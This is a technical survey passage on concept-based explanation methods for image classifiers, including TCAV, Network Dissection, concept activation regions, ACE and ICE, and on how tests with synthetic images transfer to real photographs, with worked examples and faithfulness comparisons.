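# Concept-based explanations for image classifiers and their transfer from synthetic to real data

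## What a concept-based explanation claims and why it is hard to check

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms people use to describe what they see, such as "striped", "red" or "has a hooked beak". The classifier, usually a neural network, takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as 200 species of bird. The network learns millions of internal numbers from example images, and those numbers mean nothing to a person reading them. Concept-based methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, and researchers have applied them to photographs of birds and rooms and to knee x-rays.

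Concept-based explanations are hard to check because nobody has a list of what the network really relied on when it classified an ordinary photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, say this is why automatic evaluation of explanations remains unsolved, and they cite a survey in which a third of the papers on explanation methods had no sound quantitative evaluation. Researchers get round the problem by testing on synthetic images, whose contents they chose themselves. But the methods are meant for photographs, so a good result on synthetic images is useful only to the extent that it also holds for photographs.

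### One photograph, two explanations

Someone might want to know why a classifier correctly identified the bird in a photograph as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker with a black eye, a red mark on the head and dark spots over the body.

The more familiar kind of answer is a saliency map, which shows how much each image region contributed to an output. The simplest version computes, for every pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This is the derivative $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, where $h_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for the image $x$ and $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$. Other versions trace the score backwards through the network, step by step, and divide it among the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes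 a map of this second type for a Northern Flicker. The map highlights the head, especially the eye and the red stripe, but does not show whether their colour or their shape mattered, or how important they were compared with the feathers. Maps for other bird species also almost always highlight the head or upper body.

The same researchers then split the prediction into contributions from separate units inside the network, and looked at example images for each unit to see what it stood for. They named the units "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture turned out to be the most relevant feature for this prediction, which would have been hard to guess from a saliency map centred on the head. The concept explanation therefore adds a description of the relevant features to the location shown by the saliency map. However, the names rest on what Achtibat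 and colleagues call their subjective understanding of the example images.

A saliency map also covers only one picture at a time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. This comparison doesn't show how much ears matter to the class "cat" in general. Users also can't ask a saliency map their own questions. A concept-based method can answer "how much do stripes matter to the class zebra?" with one number for all the zebra pictures.

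### The parts of a classifier and the two families of method

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's numbers and computes new ones. The numbers a layer computes for a given image are its activations. In most image classifiers, most of the layers form a backbone, which is pretrained on a large general collection of images and turns an image into features. The few remaining layers turn those features into class scores. If we split the network at some layer, we can write it as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the activations at the split and $g$ is everything after it.

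A concept here is a property of an image that people can name: a texture, a colour, a part or an object. Its meaning comes from people, not from the network, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) stresses in its definition. In practice, people often specify that meaning with example images. Kim and colleagues define "curly" by a set of hairstyles and textures, and some of their concepts rest on 30 images from a search engine. Anything else those 30 images have in common also becomes part of the concept's definition. A concept detector is any component that outputs whether a concept is present in an image.

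One family of methods leaves a trained network unchanged and searches its activations for concepts. Most often, these methods look for a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. They need concept-labelled images to run through the network, which *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues) calls a probe dataset. The other family builds the concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions.

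### Presence, place and use

Suppose the explanation for the flicker is "Northern Flicker, because of the red mark on the head". Most people will take three claims from it. The first is that the image shows a red mark on the head (presence). The second is that the detector responds to the spot where the mark is (place, technically called locality). The third is that the classifier's score for Northern Flicker depends on the mark, so that changing the network's internal value for the mark would change the score (use). Each of these claims can be true while another is false.

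A detector can correctly predict that a concept is present without responding to the part of the image where it appears. Birds with a flicker's spotted body nearly always have the other markings of a flicker, so a detector for the red mark could respond to the spots and be right almost every time. Something like this seems to happen. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps for single concepts in CBMs trained on CUB, the standard collection of labelled bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, on images where the models had predicted that concept correctly, and the maps for "leg color" did not pick out the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same for a Bewick's Wren. The maps for different concepts spread over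 the whole bird and looked alike, often with the eyes as the strongest point. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be ill suited to this job. The caution is fair, because Kim and colleagues cite work in which networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained networks. A map that highlights the wrong place may therefore be the fault of the saliency method.

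An experiment without saliency maps supports the same conclusion. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a detector for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then collected photographs in which the detector wrongly found the object, and trained a second detector with these as its only positive examples. On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the first detectors were right 81% of the time on average and the second detectors 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Since the second detectors had never been trained on an example of their object, they must have relied on whatever tends to accompany or resemble it. The two detectors for each object also had similar directions in the activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). This is weaker evidence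 than the accuracies, because the second detector's positive examples were chosen using the first detector's errors, which made the two directions more similar.

A model can use a concept in its decision even when that concept is absent from the image. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. A CBM predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary Blue Jay for this bird, including "blue crown". Since a CBM computes the class from its concept predictions, "blue crown" can contribute to the decision although the bird has no blue crown. When Koh and colleagues edit a predicted concept and watch the class change, they study the effect of a value inside the model and make no claim about the effect of the concept in reality.

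A concept can also be present in an image and correctly located without the classifier using it. Suppose the activations $h(x)$ encode the flicker's red mark and a detector finds it in the right place on the head, but the rest of the network, $g$, does not use it and classifies the bird by the spots on its body. The explanation "because of the red mark" is then false, even though it fits everything visible in the picture. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) therefore treats whether the activations retain information about a concept separately from how sensitive the class score is to it. The explanation in this example is not faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier computes.

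### Four kinds of test image

Researchers test concept-based explanations on four kinds of image, and these differ in which of the claims has a known answer.

| Kind of image | Presence | Place | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered image: a program draws it from a known scene description | Known exactly | Known to the pixel | Estimated by removing parts |
| Altered photograph: experimenters put in a known cue or a different background | Known for the cue | Known for the cue | Partly under the experimenters' control, through training |
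| Annotated photograph: people label what it shows | As good as the labels | Known only if people outlined the concept | Unknown |
| Generated image: a generative model makes or edits it, usually from a text prompt | Requested in the prompt, then checked | Usually not recorded | Unknown |

Which concepts appear in an image, and where, are facts about the image. Whoever makes the image can fix them, and a detector can be checked against them. Whether a network uses a concept is a fact about the network, so no kind of image directly establishes it. Every number in the network can be inspected, but Hesse and colleagues observe that this complete account is too complex for anyone to comprehend. The "ground truth" for concept use in an experiment is a simplification of that account.

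Hesse and colleagues built their own dataset from rendered images of FunnyBirds, cartoon-like birds with a neutral body and five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Combining 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails gives 2,592 possible birds, and the researchers chose 50 at random to serve as species. The program records which pixels belong to which part. It can also render the same scene without the beak, and the drop in the class score gives an estimate of how much the beak mattered. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing the beak does not produce an unfamiliar kind of image. The estimate assumes that the network handles each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues grant may not be true of a real network. If either the beak or the tail were enough to identify the species, removing just one of them would change the score little, and both would look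 unimportant.

Altered photographs offer less of this control but keep real textures and real light. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the Waterbirds dataset, which was made by cutting birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto other photographs of water or land. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land, while in the test images each group is split evenly. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on waterbirds over land, so its errors reveal that reliance. This works only for the background. It is as hard to tell whether the classifier uses the pasted bird's bill or feet as it is in any other photograph.

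Experimenters who use annotated photographs depend on what the annotators recorded. Some collections include outlines of objects, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took their outlines from one of these. Labels that record whether a concept is present can also be wrong for an individual picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that a CUB label may no longer fit if the photograph is cropped, or if the bird looks different because of its sex or age.

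Generated images look like photographs and allow changes that no photographer could arrange, such as the yellow crown on the Blue Jay, but they may not match the prompt. When prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the generator that Bader and colleagues used tended to produce a normal Blue Jay. They had to steer it with a second image, generated in parallel, in which the wanted feature occurred naturally. They then had another model answer questions about each result, kept at most the best 50 of every 500 images, and had people inspect a sample. The inspectors judged 98.9% of the labels correct, which makes the presence of a feature nearly as certain as in a rendered image. However, the generated images have no outline of the crown that could be used to check whether a detector locates it correctly.

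### Two senses of transfer

"Transfer from synthetic to real" can refer to an explanation method or to a concept detector. A method transfers if it passes a test on synthetic images and also passes on photographs. The second test doesn't reuse any trained model. For example, one trains a classifier on rendered birds and tests the method on it, then trains another classifier on real birds and tests the method again. A detector transfers if it learned a concept from one kind of image and still works on the other kind. A method could therefore transfer even if no single detector did, because new detectors can be trained for each kind of image.

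FunnyBirds is a test of methods, and the hope is for transfer in the first sense. Hesse and colleagues compare it to controlled laboratory research. They also tried more realistic versions with photographic backgrounds and textured parts, and their measurements hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This suggests that the plain look of the images does not determine the results. The experiment is less informative about another difference between FunnyBirds and real birds, which may matter more. The parts of a FunnyBird species are drawn at random, whereas in related species of real birds, certain colours and shapes tend to occur together, so a detector can succeed by responding to a feature that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself.

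Detectors that transfer from generated to real pictures would save time, because writing a text prompt is quicker than collecting labelled pictures for every concept. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compares concept vectors from generated pictures with those from real ones, using three image generators to make 200 pictures of each of 41 concepts. If the two sets of vectors pointed the same way, generated pictures could replace real ones. The comparison needs a baseline, because vectors for the same concept can differ even between two sets of photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from two photographic collections and found an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within each collection. A poor match between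 vectors from generated and real pictures therefore does not prove that generation caused the difference.

Bader and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from photographs to generated images. One CBM trained on CUB correctly predicted 95.9% of the relevant concept labels for CUB photographs, but it detected the newly inserted concept in only 40.8% of the generated birds. The best model tested, a CBM variant, detected it in 45.7%, and people did so in 94.0%. The figures for photographs and generated birds are not fully comparable, because the former also include the many cases where a concept is absent and the detector correctly predicts "absent". They are also hard to interpret because the generated birds were new to the detectors both in how the images were made and in the combination of features they showed, and the high human score shows only that the features were visible.

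## Finding concepts inside a trained classifier

People who want to explain a classifier usually have one that already works, and retraining it would take a lot of time and computation. The methods in this section therefore search the network's activations for concepts without changing the network. Depending on the method, a concept may be a single unit, a direction or region in activation space, or a cluster of image pieces with similar activations. Some methods require a person to name the concepts beforehand.

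### Matching single units to concepts

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. Each layer typically has a few hundred units, and each unit computes an activation map, a grid with one number for each position in the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with concept labels from people. Their probe dataset, Broden, merges several older collections and covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most of these it records which pixels show the concept.

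For each unit $k$, the method first finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and marks every position above the threshold. Call the marked positions $M_k(x)$ and the pixels that show concept $c$ $L_c(x)$. The score for the pair is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

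The sums run over all images with at least one label from the same category as $c$. A score of 1 means the unit marks exactly the pixels of the concept, and 0 means the two never overlap. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, they name the unit after the one with the highest score.

With a cut-off of 0.04, a marked area and a concept of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area. The cut-off is this low partly because the fixed threshold lets a unit mark only 0.5% of all positions. For a concept that covers 10% of positions, the unit's score could not exceed 0.05, even if every marked position lay inside the concept. According to Bau and colleagues, a different cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

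Online raters also judged whether the automatic names fitted the units of a network trained to recognise places. For each unit, they saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written for the same units. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic names, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns found there. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score even if its meaning is clear to a person.

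Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units in this network were easier to name than random mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's outputs stay the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how many of their units a person can name.

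*Network Dissection* provides evidence about whether a network represents a concept and where, but not about whether the network uses that concept to classify images, since the method never runs the part of the network that comes after the unit it examines. It also misses concepts that the network represents with several units together, which Bau and colleagues expect to be common.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

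Kim and colleagues drop the restriction to single units and look for a direction in the activations of a whole layer. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. As before, $h(x)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and $g_k$ for the rest of the network up to the score of class $k$. To find out how much stripes matter to the class zebra, one proceeds as follows:

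1. Collect a set of images that show stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record $h(x)$ for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the CAV $v$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to that surface, pointing to the striped side.
4. For each zebra image, compute how the zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along $v$. This is the directional derivative
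$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$
5. Compute the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

The derivative in step 4 depends on the rest of the network, so TCAV, unlike *Network Dissection*, provides evidence about use.

Step 3 produces a vector for any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They discard vectors that fail the test. The test is two-sided, so a score reliably below 0.5 also counts as a finding, and means that the concept tends to lower the class score.

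In two widely used networks, TCAV linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Apart from an experiment with captions in the images, much of the paper's evidence consists of results like these, which match what people expect. Kim and colleagues also suggest sorting images by their similarity to a CAV to see what the CAV represents. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar were pinstripes, probably because the example pictures of CEOs showed suits and ties.

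The accuracy of the classifier in step 3 is evidence that the network represents the concept only if it is measured on new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a linear classifier separated the training images perfectly for all 148 of their concepts. But a layer has far more activations than they had images, and with so many dimensions a flat surface can separate almost any two small sets.

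A simpler way to get the direction replaces step 3 with the difference between the mean activation of the concept images and that of the random images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) credits this variant to Martin (2019) and calculates how much the vector varies when new random images are drawn but the concept images stay the same. The total variance is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of their activations, so doubling the number of random images halves the variance. The variance also falls as $1/N$ for vectors from trained linear classifiers. The choice of variant seems to have little effect on the explanations. When *FastCAV* (2025) replaced the usual classifier in TCAV with a mean-based vector, the explanations of a standard network stayed similar.

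### A worked example with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Their means are (4, 1) for the images with stripes and (1, 1) for the random images. The difference is (3, 0), which we scale to length 1 to get the direction (1, 0). Suppose also that the gradients of the zebra score for four zebra photographs are those shown below. The dot product of each gradient with (1, 0) is its first number, which is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

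Now suppose that every photograph with stripes also shows grass, and that grass raises the second activation. The concept mean becomes (4, 5). The difference from the random mean is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | $S$ along (1, 0) | $S$ along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.10 | −0.18 |
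| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Changing only the images that define "striped" lowers the score to 0.50, which the t-test treats as no relation to the class. A user would conclude that stripes don't matter to this classifier, even though the classifier and the zebra photographs are the same as before. The drop in the score also understates the change, because the sign of $S$ flipped for three of the four photographs and the flips partly cancelled out.

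Grass can also cause the opposite mistake. If all four gradients were (0, 0.5), the classifier would respond to grass and ignore stripes. $S$ would be 0 for every photograph along (1, 0), giving a score of 0, but 0.4 for every photograph along (0.6, 0.8), giving a score of 1.

More random images would not help in either case, because they make the estimate of the random mean more precise but leave the concept mean at (4, 5). The significance test cannot detect the problem either, because it redraws only the random images. A comparison set that shows grass as often as the concept set would help. Its mean would be (1, 5), and the difference would be (3, 0) again. Kim and colleagues' relative CAV can be used for this, since it compares the concept with related concepts instead of random images, for instance stripes with dots and meshes. Anyone who renders the images can put grass into half of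 each set, whereas photographs of striped animals contain whatever grass was in the scene.

The TCAV score also doesn't depend on the size of $S$, so multiplying every gradient in the table by 100 would leave the scores unchanged. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the values of $S$ instead of counting the positive ones. In the example, this average drops from 0.175 to 0.025 when the concept images include grass. The same paper shows that people can also deliberately manipulate concept-based explanations.

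### Concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate

A CAV exists only if a flat surface can separate the images with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because a network is trained to separate classes and never receives the concept labels. They give the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the activations of the four classes cluster at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but it can't separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The difference of means also fails, because both groups have their mean in the middle of the square.

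Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which may consist of several separate pieces. They use a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two sets of activations are close together, and define the concept density at a point $z$ as

$$\rho(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\big(z, h(x_n^{+})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\big(z, h(x_n^{-})\big)$$

where the $x_n^{+}$ are images with the concept and the $x_n^{-}$ are images without it. The density is positive where examples of the concept predominate, so around both the tigers and the zebras. Computing it for every new image takes long if there are many examples, so in practice they draw the region's border with a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples. In place of the TCAV score they use the TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the region.

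They tested this on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the CUB bird photographs, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On new examples, the regions detected the concepts more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in the later layers of the networks. They then compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's images that show the concept according to human labels. This share correlated more strongly with the TCAR scores than with the TCAV scores (0.86 versus 0.52 for the birds, and 1.00 versus 0.60 for the digits). Some TCAV results looked wrong, such as a link between yellow wings and the American Crow, a black bird.

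Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the true association between classes and concepts more faithfully. But they compare the scores with how often each concept is present, which is what TCAR measures. TCAR's definition does not involve $g$, so a concept that the activations encode but $g$ ignores, like the flicker's red mark in the earlier example, can still score close to 1. TCAV measures how the class score responds to a concept, which can differ from how often the concept occurs. The link between crows and yellow wings could be an error of TCAV or a peculiarity of the network, and a correlation with human labels can't show which. The experiment is good evidence that regions detect concepts better than directions do, but not that they explain the classifier's decisions better.

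### Adding a map and an amount

TCAV produces one number for a class. It does not show where in an image the network detected the concept or how much the concept added to a particular score. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a golf ball, where "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score although one contributes far more. Their method, Visual-TCAV, adds a concept map and an attribution score.

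The method starts with a difference-of-means CAV and averages it over all positions in the image, which leaves one number $p_k$ for each unit $k$. This number expresses how strongly the unit goes along with the concept. For a new image with activation maps $F_k$, the concept map is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k F_k\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The method then rescales the map to lie between 0 and 1. The top of the scale comes from the maps of the concept's own example images and the bottom from those of the negative examples. A value near 1 therefore means that the concept is about as strong at that position as in the user's examples.

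The attribution score needs a measure of how much each activation contributed to the class score. A plain gradient is unreliable here. It can be close to zero once a feature is strong enough that more of it changes nothing, although the feature contributed a great deal. De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients instead. They begin with activation maps full of zeros, move to the real ones in 300 small steps, and add up the effect on the class score along the way. The contributions of all activations then sum to the difference between the score at the end and the score at the start. After rescaling these contributions, which we can write as $G_k$, the attribution of the concept is

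$$\mathrm{Attr} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \Big(\sum_k p_k\, G_k\Big)_{ij}$$

with rescaled versions of $M$ and $p_k$ in which negative values are zero. An activation counts only if it belongs to a unit that goes along with the concept and lies at a position where the map shows the concept. Averaging over many images, 200 per class in their experiments, gives a number for the whole class.

In one example, a network classified a spotted ox as a Dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the Dalmatian score, which plausibly explains the error. A saliency map would have shown only which part of the ox influenced the classification.

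In the worked example, the concept map would inherit the faulty direction and highlight the grass, so a person looking at it could notice the mistake. In classifiers with more than two classes, the attribution score leaves out negative contributions, so it cannot show that a concept counted against a class. De Santis and colleagues also do not assume that the attributions of different concepts add up, because overlapping concepts can share activations.

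### Discovering concepts without labels

All the methods so far depend on someone thinking of the right concept. A person would test "jersey" on a basketball classifier only if they already suspected that jerseys matter. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE takes images of one class, 50 in the paper's experiments, and cuts each at three levels of detail, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Small pieces tend to capture textures and large ones whole objects. ACE enlarges every piece to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups pieces with similar activations into clusters. It then removes pieces far from the centre of their cluster. Each cluster is treated as a concept, and its remaining pieces are the example images for computing a TCAV score.

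A person still has to name the clusters, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people could. Thirty participants saw sets of six image pieces and tried to find the one that did not belong. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56% of participants on average chose the same word or a synonym.

The clusters also affected the network's predictions. On 1,000 images, removing the five most important concepts made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. For 20 of 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of images that consisted only of important pieces scattered at random over a blank background. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

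ACE cuts pieces out of images, and a piece with an irregular outline leaves part of the rectangular frame to be filled. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the choice of filling can bias the concepts ACE finds, because the network responds to the filling as well. The same problem arises when one removes a concept from an image to test whether it mattered. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) compares how methods handle it. ACE paints the removed area grey, while a later method, MCD, uses inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible new content. But grey patches are unlike anything in the training images, and inpainting may add features to which the network also responds.

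HU-MCD, a successor of MCD, masks the gap inside the network instead of filling it. This imitates running the network on an irregularly shaped image and reduces the masked part's influence on the result. HU-MCD also replaces ACE's simple cutting with Segment Anything, a large model that finds the outlines of objects, to get pieces that people can interpret more easily. Because the masking requires changes to the network's architecture, Kumar and Ahuja could test HU-MCD on only one of their three tasks.

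Matrix factorisation finds concepts without cutting up the images. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* describes one such method, ICE. ICE runs many images of a class through the network and writes the activations at each position of each image as one row of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries, $C$ and $U$, whose product is as close as possible to $A$, by minimising $\|A - CU\|^2$. Each row of $U$ is a concept direction, and $C$ contains the amount of each concept at each position. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to each other. Kumar and Ahuja mention evidence that people find such concepts easier to interpret than those from clustering. A related method, CRAFT, repeats the factorisation at other layers to split concepts into sub-concepts.

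A small example shows how ICE uses the amount of each concept in an image to explain a class score. Suppose there are three activations at a single position and two concept directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For an image with activations (3, 2, 2), the closest mixture is 2 parts of the first concept and 1 part of the second, which gives (2, 1, 3). If the last layer computes the class score with weights (1, −1, 0.5), each unit of the first concept adds 1.5 to the score and each unit of the second subtracts 0.5. ICE therefore attributes 3.0 to the first concept and −0.5 to the second, for a total of 2.5. The network's actual score is 2.0, and the totals differ because the two concepts do not reproduce the activations exactly.

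### Do the discovered concepts account for the output?

Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers have overestimated the faithfulness of discovered concepts by measuring it badly. An explanation from one of these methods gives the amount of each concept in the image and the importance of each concept. Testing its faithfulness requires a surrogate, their term for a rule that computes class scores from the explanation alone. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the surrogate's scores match the network's.

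In their view, the surrogate should be simple because it represents the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should use everything in the explanation, and the comparison should cover all classes, not just the predicted one. The surrogate that came with ICE rebuilds the activations from the concept amounts and runs the network's own last layer on them, without using the importances. The surrogate Yeh and colleagues trained for their completeness score includes an extra two-layer network with about a million learned parameters.

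Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that remove concepts and measure the drop in score. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may change other concepts too. It can also produce activations that never occur with real images, and the network's behaviour on these is unpredictable.

Their own measure, SURF, uses a weighted sum as the surrogate. The score of class $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

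where $c_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF compares these scores with the network's in two ways. One is the mean absolute difference over all classes. The other first converts the scores to probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ and computes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$, averaged over the images. This probability error is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes.

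Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew, because the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation is unknown. The best possible explanation of a linear last layer is its own weights, so they first used these as the concepts and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally made the concept directions random too. They used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which they had adapted to the Caltech-101 collection of object photographs. The table gives the probability error under each surrogate.

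| Explanation | SURF's weighted sum | ICE's rebuilt activations | Yeh and colleagues' trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Own directions, random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random directions and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. With ICE's surrogate, an explanation with random importances looks perfect. With the trained surrogate, the completely random explanation does best, presumably because a network of that size can learn to classify objects from almost any set of directions, so the success would come from the surrogate rather than the concepts. The last column shows the variant trained with a common classification loss. Another variant, trained to match the scores, had an error of 0.883 for all three explanations.

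They then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods with five concepts per class. On the object photographs, the probability error was 0.878 for CRAFT, 0.628 for ICE, 0.426 for MCD and 0.384 for HU-MCD. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active units, had the lowest error at 0.195, which still left about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. For a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation missed the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average. For a MobileNetV2 that predicts facial attributes, MCD's explanation got 96.6% of the attributes right, but only three of the methods clearly beat chance. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and they soon levelled off.

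For most of the methods, the top class under SURF was nearly always right, including for 98.9% of the images with ICE and 99.7% with HU-MCD. But the explanation with random importances also reached 97.5%, so a high figure is weak evidence of faithfulness and little reason to think the results above are too harsh.

A better defence of the methods is that ICE finds its zebra concepts in pictures of zebras, while SURF uses them to compute a zebra score for pictures of everything else. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main reason for the large errors. Whether it is a fault depends on what one wants to explain. The zebra concepts only need to work on zebras to explain why a picture of a zebra got a high zebra score. But to explain why the network scored zebra above horse, the horse concepts must also give the right horse score for that picture, and the results suggest that they usually don't.

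*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (a September 2026 preprint) does not discuss SURF, but its theorems answer part of the objection. They apply to any method that converts activations into concept amounts (an encoder $E$) and can convert the amounts back into activations (a decoder $D$). The *reconstruction error* RE is the typical distance between the real activations $h(x)$ and the rebuilt ones $D(E(h(x)))$. The *fidelity error* FE is the typical difference between the network's output and its output from the rebuilt activations. The *model completeness error* MCE is the smallest error that any function could achieve when computing the network's output from the concept amounts. The main result is

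$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L \cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

where $L$ is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network is one of the functions that MCE allows. The second follows from the definition of $L$. In the example with the activations (3, 2, 2), the rebuilt activations were off by (1, 1, −1), which has length 1.73. For a linear last layer with a single output, $L$ is the length of the weight vector, here 1.5. The score can therefore be off by at most 2.60, and it was off by 0.5.

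If both the decoder and the rest of the network are linear, the concept contributions also sum exactly to the score from the rebuilt activations. In the example, 3.0 and −0.5 sum to 2.5. A person who reads an ICE explanation then only has to add up the contributions, so rebuilding the activations doesn't make the explanation harder to follow. This weakens the complaint about ICE's complicated surrogate, but ICE's own measure still can't detect wrong importances. The framework's separate *attribution error*, which compares the network's score with the sum of the contributions, can detect them.

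The guarantee is consistent with the poor results under SURF, because it holds for any set of images but permits a large error if the concepts rebuild those images badly. The preprint also includes an experiment on a ResNet-50 with 25,000 photographs per run, five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound when the network was split just before the last layer, and about a tenth when it was split one step earlier. These ratios measure how loose the bound is, not how large the errors were. The theory is much less useful for methods with a nonlinear decoder, since the bound on their attribution error was several hundred times the actual error. It does not apply to TCAV, because a single CAV has no decoder.

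A set of concepts can be complete even if nobody can name them. The preprint states that its guarantees do not cover meaning, and the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues shows why. After the rotation, the 256 mixed units still determined the network's output exactly, so they would be a perfectly complete set of concepts, but most of the detectors that people could have named were gone.

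## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

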